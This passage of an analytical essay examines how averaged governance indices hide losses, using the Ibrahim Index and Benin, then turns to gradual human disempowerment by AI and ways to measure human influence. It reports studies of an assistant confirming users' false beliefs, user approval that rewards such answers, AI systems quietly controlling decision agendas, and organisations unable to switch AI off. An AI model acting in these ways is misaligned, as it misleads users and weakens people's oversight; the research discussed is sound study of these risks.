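| Average of the other 11 sub-categories | +1.0 | 11/16 | +0.7 |
| Overall score | +2.6 | | +2.6 |

The third row is calculated from the other figures. A 4.65-point rise in economic foundations would have been enough to offset the fall in participation, and Benin's rise was more than two and a half times that. If participation had started high enough, it could have fallen by about 60 points before the overall score dropped below its 2016 level.

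A geometric mean depends on levels as well as changes. The next table shows the geometric mean of all 16 sub-categories for three assumed starting levels of participation. It assumes that the other 15 had equal scores in each year, set to reproduce Benin's overall scores of 57.5 in 2016 and 60.1 in 2025. The last column applies a floor of 30 to participation.

| Participation, 2016 to 2025 | Geometric mean, 2016 to 2025 | Floor of 30 |
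|---|---|---|
| 70 to 51.4 | 57.4 to 60.1 | met in both years |
| 50 to 31.4 | 57.5 to 59.4 | met in both years |
| 30 to 11.4 | 56.9 to 56.9 | breached in 2025 |

The third row is unlikely because the elections indicator must have started at 36.3 or more to lose 36.3 points, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes Benin's elections before 2016 as generally free and competitive. In the more plausible rows, the geometric mean still rises by at least 1.9 points. UNDP's approach of averaging arithmetically within categories and geometrically between them gives a similar rise of about 2.3 points. That figure assumes that all four categories started at the same level, that nothing else in participation's category changed, and that the other two categories shared the remaining gain.

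Because participation fell by 18.6 points, a floor of 30 would have registered the loss only if participation had started below 48.6. A veto on large falls from a fixed starting year would work better if its threshold were low enough. The 20-point threshold used earlier as an example would catch the fall in the elections indicator but just miss the fall in participation.

As in the break-even examples, changing participation's weight would have had a larger effect than changing the type of mean. Benin's arithmetic mean would not have risen if participation had about 18% of the weight, nearly three times its current share, and the other 15 sub-categories shared the rest equally. For Africa as a whole, participation would need about 19% of the weight.

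The choice of indicators also matters. The Atlantic Council's *Weakening democratic checks and regional insecurity put Benin’s future at risk* (2026) uses a Freedom Index with political, economic and legal parts, and measures prosperity separately. Benin's overall Freedom Index score fell over the past decade, overwhelmingly because of its political score. The Atlantic Council traces the fall to President Patrice Talon, who took office in 2016. He argued that Benin had a "corrupt democracy" that stood in the way of development, and he greatly strengthened the executive. Comparing only the two headline scores would give a reader opposite impressions of Benin.

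It is also unclear how much welfare in Benin improved as participation fell. The category that rose most measures public administration, business conditions, infrastructure and the rural economy, which support welfare but are not welfare itself. In a survey by the research network Afrobarometer, published by allAfrica as *Les difficultés économiques persistent, tandis que l'appréciation de l'action publique reste contrastée*, 61% of Beninese called their living conditions bad, barely changed since 2014. But the shares of people who had gone without cash, medical care or clean water fell by 5 to 9 percentage points after 2020, and 60% thought corruption had recently declined, compared with 17% in 2014. The index may therefore overstate welfare gains as well as hide the loss of influence.

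### Losses that the category scores hide

Benin's loss is easy to find for anyone who looks one or two levels down. In Ethiopia, even the category score points the wrong way. allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Governance Trajectory Shows 'Warning Signs' Despite Modest Gains* gives these changes over the decade:

| Ethiopia | Change |
|---|---|
| Overall score | +1.8 |
| Participation, Rights & Inclusion | +2.7 |
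| Rights | −10.4 |
| Women's equality | +10.7 |
| Security & Safety | −11.8 |
| Accountability & Transparency | +10.0 |

A reader who looked past the overall score to the category for rights would find an improvement there. The gain in women's equality cancelled out the fall in rights, and participation and inclusion must have risen by a combined 10.5 points or so. In Kenya, the same category rose by 1.9 points. Protection against discrimination rose by 33.3 points, while freedom of association and assembly fell by 12.5 and media freedom by 12.8.

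A rising overall score can also hide losses other than a loss of influence. Liberia's overall score rose by 1.2 points while its anti-corruption score fell by 12.2, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Anti-Corruption Performance Declines* (2026). But its rights score rose by 7 points, and it ranked eighth in Africa for participation.

### Who noticed

The Foundation openly explains in its 2026 report that gains in economic opportunity and human development drove the overall score, "outweighing deterioration in security, rights and participation". It also publishes every sub-category and indicator separately on the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Ibrahim Index of African Governance (IIAG) Data Portal*. Ibrahim has compared the index to a dashboard, and it does have separate measures like one, but it also has an overall score.

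Journalists reported the declines. Africanews led with declining democracy and rights and mentioned the higher overall scores further down. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *With foreign aid slashed, Africa must 'own its own future'* (2026), reported a slight improvement despite worse security, rule of law and respect for civil rights. These reports are good evidence that a headline score need not mislead the press when its publisher draws attention to the declines it hides. They are weaker evidence about an index whose publisher has reasons not to mention them, such as a government scoring itself.

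In Benin, La Nouvelle Tribune opened its article with the country's rank and strong economic performance, and discussed participation in the second half. The Foundation's labels encourage this emphasis. The Foundation classes Benin among the countries whose improvement is speeding up because the label is based on the overall score, so a country can lose 36 points on democratic elections and still receive the most favorable label.

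Adeelah Kodabux directs a research and advocacy organisation in Mauritius. In *A dangerous trade-off*, a guest post for the Foundation, Kodabux (2024) wrote that governments use the index as a ranking when that suits their image and ignore the data that signal problems. In her view, African governments were prioritising economic and human development while neglecting participation, rights and security.

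She was writing about the 2024 edition, which covered 2014 to 2023 and had a gloomier headline. Semafor's *Growing insecurity in Africa stalls democratic progress* (2024) reported that progress in overall governance had halted in 2022 and that half of Africa's people lived in countries where governance had worsened over the decade. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2024 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2024) found that, of the 96 indicators, the public's view of economic opportunities had fallen the most, by 12.4 points. In both editions political losses accompanied economic gains, and whether the headline was good or bad depended largely on whether the gains outweighed the losses. The scores are hard to compare across the two editions because the Foundation sets the bounds for each from that edition's own data.

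### Can there be a trade-off?

Nathalie Delapalme, the Foundation's executive director, told Radio France Internationale that no trade-off is possible, because economic and human development cannot last without real progress in participation, security and the rule of law. In the Foundation's formula, however, a point gained in development offsets a point lost in those areas.

The two are compatible if Delapalme is making a prediction. She may accept that a country with better roads and worse elections is doing slightly better today, but expect it to do worse later. But most people read a governance score as a judgement about whether a country is on a good path, and on her account Benin isn't. If the Foundation believes that economic gains are fragile without participation, it could give participation more weight or add a veto on large falls in participation. It could also keep the formula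 and always print the change in participation beside the overall score.

The Foundation's supporting evidence is that economic opportunity improved more, on average, in countries where security and rule of law also improved. According to Afric Telegraph, 20 countries improved on both, while another 25 improved on economic opportunity as their security and rule of law worsened. The allAfrica interview puts the number of countries that improved across the different areas at 22, including Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco, Rwanda and Senegal.

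These counts are not fully consistent. Security and rule of law worsened in 34 countries, so at most 20 can have improved, and the 22 must refer to some other combination. The 25 and the 20 add up to 45, one more than the 44 countries whose economic opportunity improved. That is a discrepancy of only one country, but the groups are small enough that Benin's gain alone adds about half a point to the average of whichever group contains it.

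The comparison also omits participation and looks instead at security and the rule of law. A country whose streets became safer and courts quicker would count as a joint improver even if its elections became a formality. To support Delapalme's claim about participation, the Foundation would need to compare economic gains in countries where participation rose with those in countries where it fell. Benin, which had the largest economic gain, would be in the second group.

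If "faster" refers to the overall score, the claim is close to a matter of arithmetic. A country that improves in every category will usually gain more overall than one that improves in some and declines in others, because the overall score is their average. The version about economic gains avoids this problem, but several explanations would produce the same pattern:

- Wars and coups damage the economy and the courts together. Seven of the ten countries with the biggest overall declines had at least one coup during the decade.
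- Growth may come first and pay for better policing and courts.
- Countries that start with low scores have more room to improve on everything.
- Competent governments may do well on both sides without either one causing the other.

The Atlantic Council's *Institutional architecture and prosperity* (2026) uses its own data to make the related argument that a country's weakest institutions hold back its prosperity, however strong its other institutions are. Its opening example compares Nigeria and Qatar, which have almost the same total score on the Freedom Index (50.8 and 49.7). Nigeria is relatively strong on political institutions, while Qatar is strong on economic and legal ones but has very little political competition. Qatar is also far richer, but largely because of its natural gas, so the comparison does little to support the argument.

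Even a clean ten-year comparison might not settle Delapalme's claim, which is about the long run. Benin's roads, offices and power lines could keep improving for years before anyone knew whether weaker elections had made them harder to maintain. A better test would compare countries where participation fell in one decade with countries that started with similar incomes and kept their participation, following both groups' economies through the next decade. Causal studies of democracy and growth attempt something like this, using longer records than the index has.

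## Whether influence can be traded for welfare

Delapalme predicts that Africa's economic gains will not last if participation keeps falling. She values influence because it protects later welfare. Someone who thinks she is wrong could still object to Benin's rising score because they value influence for its own sake, and so see losing a real choice at elections as a loss even if the roads stay good. That objection needs different evidence from Delapalme's prediction.

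### Two reasons to value influence

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which people are happy and flourishing while benevolent AI systems fundamentally control their society. Someone who values only welfare would have no complaint about that society as it stands, but someone who values influence in itself would think its people lack something important. Forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, although surveys can measure how many people take each side.

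The protective claim is that the population needs some way to object in case the AI systems stop being benevolent or their owners change their minds. A simple model shows why this matters even to someone who cares only about welfare. Suppose two countries both have a welfare score of 0.80, and each year there is a 2% chance that whoever holds power cuts welfare in half. In the first country, people have enough influence to reverse the cut after a year. In the second they don't, so the cut is permanent. Over 30 years, welfare would average about 0.79 in the first country and 0.70 in the second.

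If the second country started at 0.90, its average would still be only 0.78. A person who cares only about welfare should therefore refuse to give up her influence for an immediate gain of 0.10, even though an index of current welfare would count the trade as a large improvement. She needs a gain of about 0.11 to come out even, but if the yearly risk of a cut is 1%, a gain of 0.06 is enough. The protective claim therefore allows influence to be traded for welfare, but at a rate that depends on the risk of a cut and how hard a cut is to reverse, neither of which appears in this year's figures.

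The model also assumes that people use their influence to protect their welfare. Voters sometimes support policies that make them poorer, and if they did so often enough, influence would threaten welfare. Someone who values only welfare still has a reason to track influence separately, because she needs to know whether the arrangements that produced the current welfare score are still in place. Averaging the two would hide the case she worries about, in which welfare rises while the arrangements that support it weaken.

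### The argument from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed case for the protective claim in a world with advanced AI. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to work at all. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society without it.

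| System | How it has depended on people | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70% | Workers, and with them the wages that let people spend |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and citizens who mostly obey the law willingly | Taxes on wages, and the police officers and clerks who can refuse an order |
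| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out | Writers, performers and companions, and eventually much of the audience |

Competition then drives the replacement. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fear a neighbour that does not. Nobody has to intend the result, and the AI systems don't have to seek power. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These states can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

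The obvious remedies may move the problem elsewhere, because each relies more on another institution that is also coming to need people less. If the state taxed the machines' owners and paid everyone an income, people like the warehouse worker would depend on the state, which would no longer depend on their taxes. If voters gave the government more control over AI-made media to protect themselves, it would gain power over what they believe.

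Lost influence may be hard to recover. Even states that treated people terribly needed them as soldiers and workers. This need left people some leverage and eventually brought down many states that could not meet basic needs. Automation could remove this limit on states. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a more ordinary obstacle to recovery. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical ability to switch off an AI system, but be unable to do so in practice because nobody remembers how to do the work without it. Independent backup systems, rehearsed procedures for switching over and staff who keep their skills would reduce this risk.

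The harm to welfare could come late. After years of rising incomes, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities hard to afford in an apparently rich economy. By then people would have lost most of their means of preventing it.

### Doubts about the argument

One objection is that people can keep their economic power without working. The rough notes in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, posted on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, point out that humans own the capital, so its income will go to them by default once wages disappear. AI systems could invest on their owners' behalf. If the AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it heavily and give the revenue to humans.

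This works well for people who own a lot of capital, but most people own little. It also relies on governments continuing to enforce property rights when they no longer need the owners. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments or a state payment has nothing to fall back on. The notes accept that economic power would become highly concentrated, but claim that some humans would stay in control. They estimate that the disempowerment of everyone, even if AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

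That figure is a guess made in the notes after a couple of days' reading, but the distinction behind it is useful. It is much easier to see how a million warehouse workers would lose their influence than how the president of the United States or the head of a leading AI company would. But for an index of human influence, the two outcomes are close. If a few hundred people decide everything, nearly everyone has lost their influence, even though average wealth could still rise. To avoid treating a few very powerful owners as evidence that humans are still in charge, a publisher would need to count the people who lack influence, as Alkire and Foster's method does for deprivations.

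The second objection is that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement. Human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and an AI system that shared people's goals might pursue those goals better than they could. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* even says that refusing to hand over control in that case could be a grave mistake. This is a fair challenge to any measure that counts every automated decision as a loss, since a patient who follows good medical advice has not lost control of her life.

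In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit responds by asking who the AI would be aligned with. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, so a citizen has no particular reason to expect one that faithfully represents her. By the time very capable systems exist, weaker ones will already have changed what those companies and governments want. A good handover may still be possible, but "the AI is aligned" is not enough reassurance unless people also know whom it is aligned with and whether they can reverse the handover if it turns out to be a mistake.

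A third doubt is whether the work is needed yet. A slow loss gives people years to understand the problem, and they will have better AI systems to help them solve it, so researchers could reasonably concentrate on sudden dangers first. But people can only use that time if they notice the loss. If every headline score is rising, and each step brings cheaper goods and shorter queues, it may be hard to persuade anyone that there is something to fix. The case for waiting therefore depends on setting up separate measures of influence now.

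The evidence from rentier states is weaker than it first looks. People in oil-rich Kuwait live long lives, so a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can still provide for them. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over very long periods, rather than comparing oil states with others at one time, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce authoritarian rule. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Even Kuwait depends on officials, soldiers and foreign workers, so none of these countries is a full test of what happens when an economy can do without people.

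The dependence argument therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. It plausibly explains how welfare and influence could diverge, but how far they would diverge is much less certain. An index builder may still want a separate figure for influence without believing that total disempowerment is likely, because in the two-country model a yearly risk of 1% was enough to make present welfare a misleading guide.

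### Weak and strong sustainability

Ecological economists have had a similar argument about nature for decades. They treat forests, fisheries and a stable climate as natural capital, a stock that yields benefits year after year, alongside produced capital such as machines and buildings. Under weak sustainability, a country may run down its natural capital if it builds up enough other capital to compensate. Under strong sustainability, some natural capital has no substitute, so the country has to maintain it separately.

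The World Bank's measure of adjusted net saving follows the weak view. In outline:

adjusted net saving = national saving − wear on produced capital + spending on education − depletion of natural resources − damage from pollution

Suppose a country saves 6% of its income after allowing for wear, spends 4% on education, and uses up minerals and forests worth 8%. Its adjusted net saving is 2%, so it passes. Herman Daly, who did much to develop the strong view, objected that different kinds of capital often work together and can't replace each other. For example, more fishing boats don't increase the catch when it is limited by the number of fish left in the sea.

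The disagreement comes down to the same number as the choice of mean. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. For the generalised mean with power p:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

| Rule | p | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | infinite |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | approaching −∞ | 0 |

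In the 1970s, Robert Solow and John Hartwick studied economies that use up a finite resource. If the elasticity of substitution between produced capital and the resource (σ) is 1, and capital contributes more to output than the resource does, people can keep consumption constant forever by investing the income from the resource. If σ is below 1 and technology doesn't improve, consumption must eventually fall towards zero. An index builder who chooses between the geometric and the harmonic mean makes a similar assumption about welfare and influence, usually without an estimate of σ.

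The weak view can miss the risk that a substitute won't last, as happened on the Pacific island of Nauru. Phosphate mining made its people rich for a time but destroyed much of the island's interior. The government put part of the money into a trust fund meant to replace the phosphate income, then lost most of the fund through overspending and bad investments. Financial capital had replaced natural capital on paper, but the fund could disappear far faster than the land could be restored. A guaranteed income that replaces wages could have the same weakness, because a government can cut a payment in one budget, while people may need decades to regain their bargaining power.

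Strong sustainability allows some losses, so a country can cut down one wood and plant another. Defenders of the view usually reserve strict protection for critical natural capital, which people need and cannot replace. An index could likewise allow one kind of influence to substitute for another. If fewer people vote in local elections but a new citizens' assembly can overrule the council, people may have lost no influence overall. The index's builder would set a separate minimum for whatever influence people need to recover the other kinds, such as the power to remove a government.

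The comparison is weakest on whether influence is irreplaceable. Extinction is permanent, whereas Spain and Poland returned to democracy after decades without it, and Chile after more than 16 years. These cases are good evidence that lost influence has often been recoverable. But Polish workers forced their government to negotiate in 1980 by occupying the shipyards, and a strike would have achieved much less if machines could have built the ships. Past recoveries are therefore least informative about the situation the dependence argument describes.

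### What people say they would trade

Fleurbaey wanted the weights to come from people's own preferences, and the OECD's Better Life Index lets anyone set their own. Visitors to its website rate 11 topics from 0 to 5, including health, income, safety and civic engagement. The website converts the ratings into weights for an arithmetic mean. If someone gives civic engagement a 3 and everything else a 5, civic engagement gets 3 ÷ 53, or 5.7%, of the weight. It would get 9.1% if she rated every topic equally.

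Carlotta Balestra, Romina Boarini and Elena Tosetto analysed the answers of nearly 130,000 users in 2018. Health, education and life satisfaction ranked highest in OECD countries, while civic engagement has usually ranked last. Civic engagement mattered more to older users than to younger ones, and was particularly important to users in South America. An index that followed the typical user's priorities would give influence even less weight than equal weighting does. If influence had a weight of 5.7%, a rise of 0.018 in each of the other ten topics would hide a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.30.

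These ratings don't show how much welfare people would accept in exchange for influence. The users chose to visit the website, so they don't represent their countries. They rated how important each topic felt, but nobody asked them how much health or income would make up for losing a vote. The index also measures civic engagement by voter turnout and by how far governments consult people on new regulations. A user could care deeply about being able to remove her government and still think turnout a poor measure of that.

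In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot compiled 136 aspects of well-being and surveyed about 4,600 Americans. Respondents repeatedly chose between two options that gave them more of some aspects and less of others. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth relative to the rest.

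Some questions asked respondents about their own lives, and others asked them to vote between policies that would affect everyone in the country. In the personal choices, family, health, security, values and freedom ranked high. In the policy choices, respondents also placed a high value on political rights, the morality of others and compassion towards people who struggle. The policy questions matter most for influence, since people who care little about their own vote can still care a great deal about everyone's rights.

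This is much closer to what an index builder needs, because each answer required a trade-off. But the options were imaginary, so respondents could favour political rights without giving anything up. The estimates concern small changes, so they can't show what people would accept in exchange for losing most of their influence. All the respondents were American, and people who have never lived without political rights may misjudge their value in either direction. Neither survey can test the protective claim, because respondents reported what they want, not what will happen to their welfare.

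### Whether democracy raises welfare

The best evidence on whether influence can be traded for welfare comes from countries that gained or lost democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson (2019), used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It looked at changes within each country, because democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. It also adjusted for GDP in several previous years, because countries often become democratic after an economic slump and might have recovered anyway. As a further check, it used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change.

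"Democracy Does Cause Growth" found that becoming a democracy raised GDP per head by about 20% over the following 25 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. This effect is substantial but would look small in a welfare index. On UNDP's scale, 20% more income raises a country's income score by 0.028 and its HDI by about 0.01. If economic growth were democracy's only benefit, giving influence half the weight of an index would greatly overstate democracy's value. And if losing democracy lowered income equally slowly, the drop could take decades to become visible.

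Other economists dispute the finding. In 2008, Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ali Ulubaşoğlu combined 483 estimates from 84 studies and found no direct effect of democracy on growth, although they found indirect benefits, for example through better education and greater political stability. In 2016, Julia Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin asked 165 country experts why each transition had happened. When they kept only the transitions that had little to do with the economy, the positive effect disappeared. Their method directly addresses the problem of recovery from slumps, but it relies on experts' judgements and leaves fewer transitions to study.

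The evidence on health is somewhat better. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) used surveys from 28 African countries to compare children born to the same mother before and after democratisation, which rules out many explanations based on differences between families. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12% of the average, in countries that became democratic after the Cold War. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2019) compared countries that became democratic with similar countries that did not. Ten years after the change, adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, was on average 3% higher in the countries that became democratic.

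Michael Ross (2006) reached the opposite conclusion about children. He noticed that earlier studies tended to leave out autocracies with good health records, because those countries published little data. Once he filled the gaps and allowed for fixed differences between countries, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. His results and Kudamatsu's can both be right, since his is a worldwide average and Kudamatsu's concerns African countries in one period. But missing data of the kind Ross found could seriously distort any comparison between countries.

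Two studies come closer to measuring influence itself, because in each a group gained a say while the political system otherwise stayed much the same. Grant Miller (2008) compared American states, which gave women the vote in different years, and found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15% after they did so, as local governments spent more on public health. In Brazil, paper ballots were so hard to fill in that many votes from less educated people did not count. Electronic voting machines fixed this, and Thomas Fujiwara (2015) used their gradual introduction to measure the effect. Governments moved spending towards health care, and less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. He found no such improvement among more educated mothers, whose votes had mostly counted already, so the result is much less likely to be a coincidence.

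These are good reasons to believe that influence has sometimes protected welfare, particularly for people who previously had little influence. None of the studies can show how well it would do so in an economy that no longer needed human workers. The Brazilian result is the most encouraging on this point, since the voting machines changed whose votes counted without changing anyone's value as a worker, so votes can apparently change budgets by themselves. But Brazilian politicians still had to run a country on its people's labour and taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to have less effect when that is no longer true.

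### Conversations that users rate highly

If people could feel themselves losing influence, they might resist without any index. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something related in individual conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using software that summarises groups of conversations so that researchers don't read private messages.

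They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for each problem:

- Reality distortion, for example when the assistant confirms a user's belief that the government is following him
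- Value judgement distortion, for example when a user lets the assistant decide whether her partner is a bad person
- Action distortion, for example when a user sends messages to a partner exactly as the assistant wrote them

One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two severe problems were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

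Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up some 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret something often don't return to say so.

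Errors could also push the rates up. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but there are only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the model wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for about two thirds of the measured rate of reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

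Users had marked a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three problems, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had been distorted, partly because those signs often included regret.

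A company that relied on users' approval would therefore see high marks for some of the conversations most likely to mislead those users. Training on that approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement. Selecting the replies it scored highest neither reduced disempowering answers nor increased them much. The model gave little protection, though its scores did not show the preference for such answers that users seemed to have.

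The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed as the assistant made fewer technical mistakes.

None of this measures human influence over institutions. Someone can follow an assistant's advice on every text message and still vote, strike and run for office, and a thumbs up measures much less than welfare. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. The ratings do show that people's satisfaction at the time is a poor way to detect this kind of loss, especially when the loss is a false belief. To find out whether the approval lasts, researchers would have to ask the same users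 again weeks or months later, after they had lived with what they sent, decided or believed.

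## Measures of human influence over AI-run systems and how to combine them

People's satisfaction may not reveal a loss of influence, so an index needs to measure influence more directly. Researchers have proposed measures ranging from the share of a country's corporate decisions that AI makes to the number of outcomes one person can still bring about. Most of these measures already combine several figures, and whatever this hides stays hidden when the measure is added to an index.

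### Counting what AI does

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state.

| System | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI creates; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are |
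| State | How complex laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them; AI's role in legal work and policymaking; how far democratic processes still affect outcomes |

The last indicator in the table tracks human influence most closely but is among the hardest to measure, so an average would consist mostly of figures that are easier to measure, such as labour's share of GDP and the length of laws.

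Averaging the three systems would also hide where people still have leverage. Suppose people in one country score 0.50 on influence over each system, while people in another score 0.90 on the state and 0.30 on the other two. Both countries average 0.50. People in the second country might use their control of the government to win back influence over firms and media. People in the first have no system they control as strongly, but their influence isn't very weak in any of them either. Which country is safer is debatable, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell them apart.

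*Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's growing influence over economic, cultural and social systems and shows them beside recent news. Subtracting such figures from 1 would give a valid measure of human influence only if every gain for AI were a loss for people. For example, a town council that uses AI to check a developer's 900-page planning application gives AI a larger role, but may also gain more say over the development.

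*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection to many proposed metrics. If everyone uses AI to write code, programmers have not necessarily lost anything important, and many people will be glad of the help. The post suggests adding interviews with the people who use AI in each field, and looking for other signs of disempowerment:

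- People can no longer predict important features of what a system will do.
- They report feeling disempowered.
- They approve the AI's decisions without really checking them.

Self-reports can be unreliable, since users in the Claude study tended to approve of conversations that risked misleading them. It is easier to test whether people approve AI recommendations without checking them. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI covers. But a falling override rate can mean opposite things, as these invented figures show.

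| | Two years ago | Now, with better AI | Now, with careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Recommendations that reviewers override | 10% | 2% | 2% |

The LessWrong post's solution is to send reviewers some recommendations that they should reject and count how many they approve. The careful reviewers would catch all of these, and the careless ones would catch a fifth.

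One reply to the post warns that this test mostly finds the failures its designers expect. The test also misses institutions that ignore a correct warning, for example because they fear liability. An analyst could measure both how often reviewers catch errors and how often managers act on their warnings, but should multiply the two rates rather than average them. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and managers act on half of the warnings, people correct 40% of the errors. Averaging the rates would give 65%, which would greatly overstate people's control.

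### Who can settle a vote

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whenever they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which of the possible groups can settle a choice
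- the size of the minimal coalitions, which would stop being decisive if any member left
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

They also describe three ways people can lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In AI agenda control, people still make the final choice, but an AI system shapes the list of options.

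A simple example is a five-person town council that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows the effect of each kind of loss.

| Council | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of them | Human share of their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 100% |
| Three people, after two seats disappear | 2 | 3 | 100% |
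| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| Five people and two AI systems | 4 | 35 | 71% |
| Five people choosing from an AI's shortlist | 3 | 10 | 100% |

Each metric alone can miss a loss of human influence. Human share does not change when two people lose their seats. Minimal coalitions grow when two AI systems join the five people, just as they would if two residents joined instead. Averaging relative coalition size and human share would show an improvement from 1.00 to 1.02 ((4/3 + 5/7) ÷ 2), because the larger coalitions would more than offset the lower human share.

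The shortlist changes none of the figures, so a measure based only on the final vote would miss agenda control. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people never learn what the AI left out. An analyst can detect it by treating the choice of options as part of the decision. Under this approach, three council members can pass a new proposal only if the AI puts it on the list, while the AI can block the proposal alone by leaving it off.

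The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. If that coalition is one AI system, people have no influence. But a family that must agree unanimously on every choice also has only one minimal coalition, the whole family, so an alarm would need to be based on the size and composition of minimal coalitions as well as their number.

Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to leave the end state because the AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many linked institutions would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

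They recommend requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The right level would depend on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. On the five-seat council, a rule that every minimal coalition must include at least one person would allow two AI seats but not three. With two AI seats, one person and both AI systems could still outvote the other two people. Requiring a human majority in every minimal coalition would allow only one AI seat.

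These rules count seats, so a person who approved whatever the AI proposed would satisfy them. The council example also has a clear voting rule, but many real organisations do not, so an analyst would have to work out who can settle or block a decision in practice. The analyst would also have to choose which decisions to include. If people keep control of 95 decisions about parking and lose control of five about the budget, an average over all 100 will look excellent.

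RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models would affect human decisions in particular settings. These audits would be most informative if they listed the major decisions separately.

### What one person can still secure

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a narrower case, in which an AI can only give advice and a person is free to ignore it. He sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

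1. It should not rest on an assumption about how likely various goals are.
2. It should measure the ability to change outcomes, and not how good the outcomes happen to be.
3. The AI's power should be zero when its messages have no effect, and match that of an AI acting directly when the person follows all its advice.
4. It should allow an analyst to calculate a loss, by comparing what the person could achieve at the start with what she can achieve now.

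Oberman tests existing measures against these requirements.

| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | Averages the best results an agent could achieve across many possible goals | Depends on how likely each goal is, and gives a high score to someone who gets good results whatever she does |
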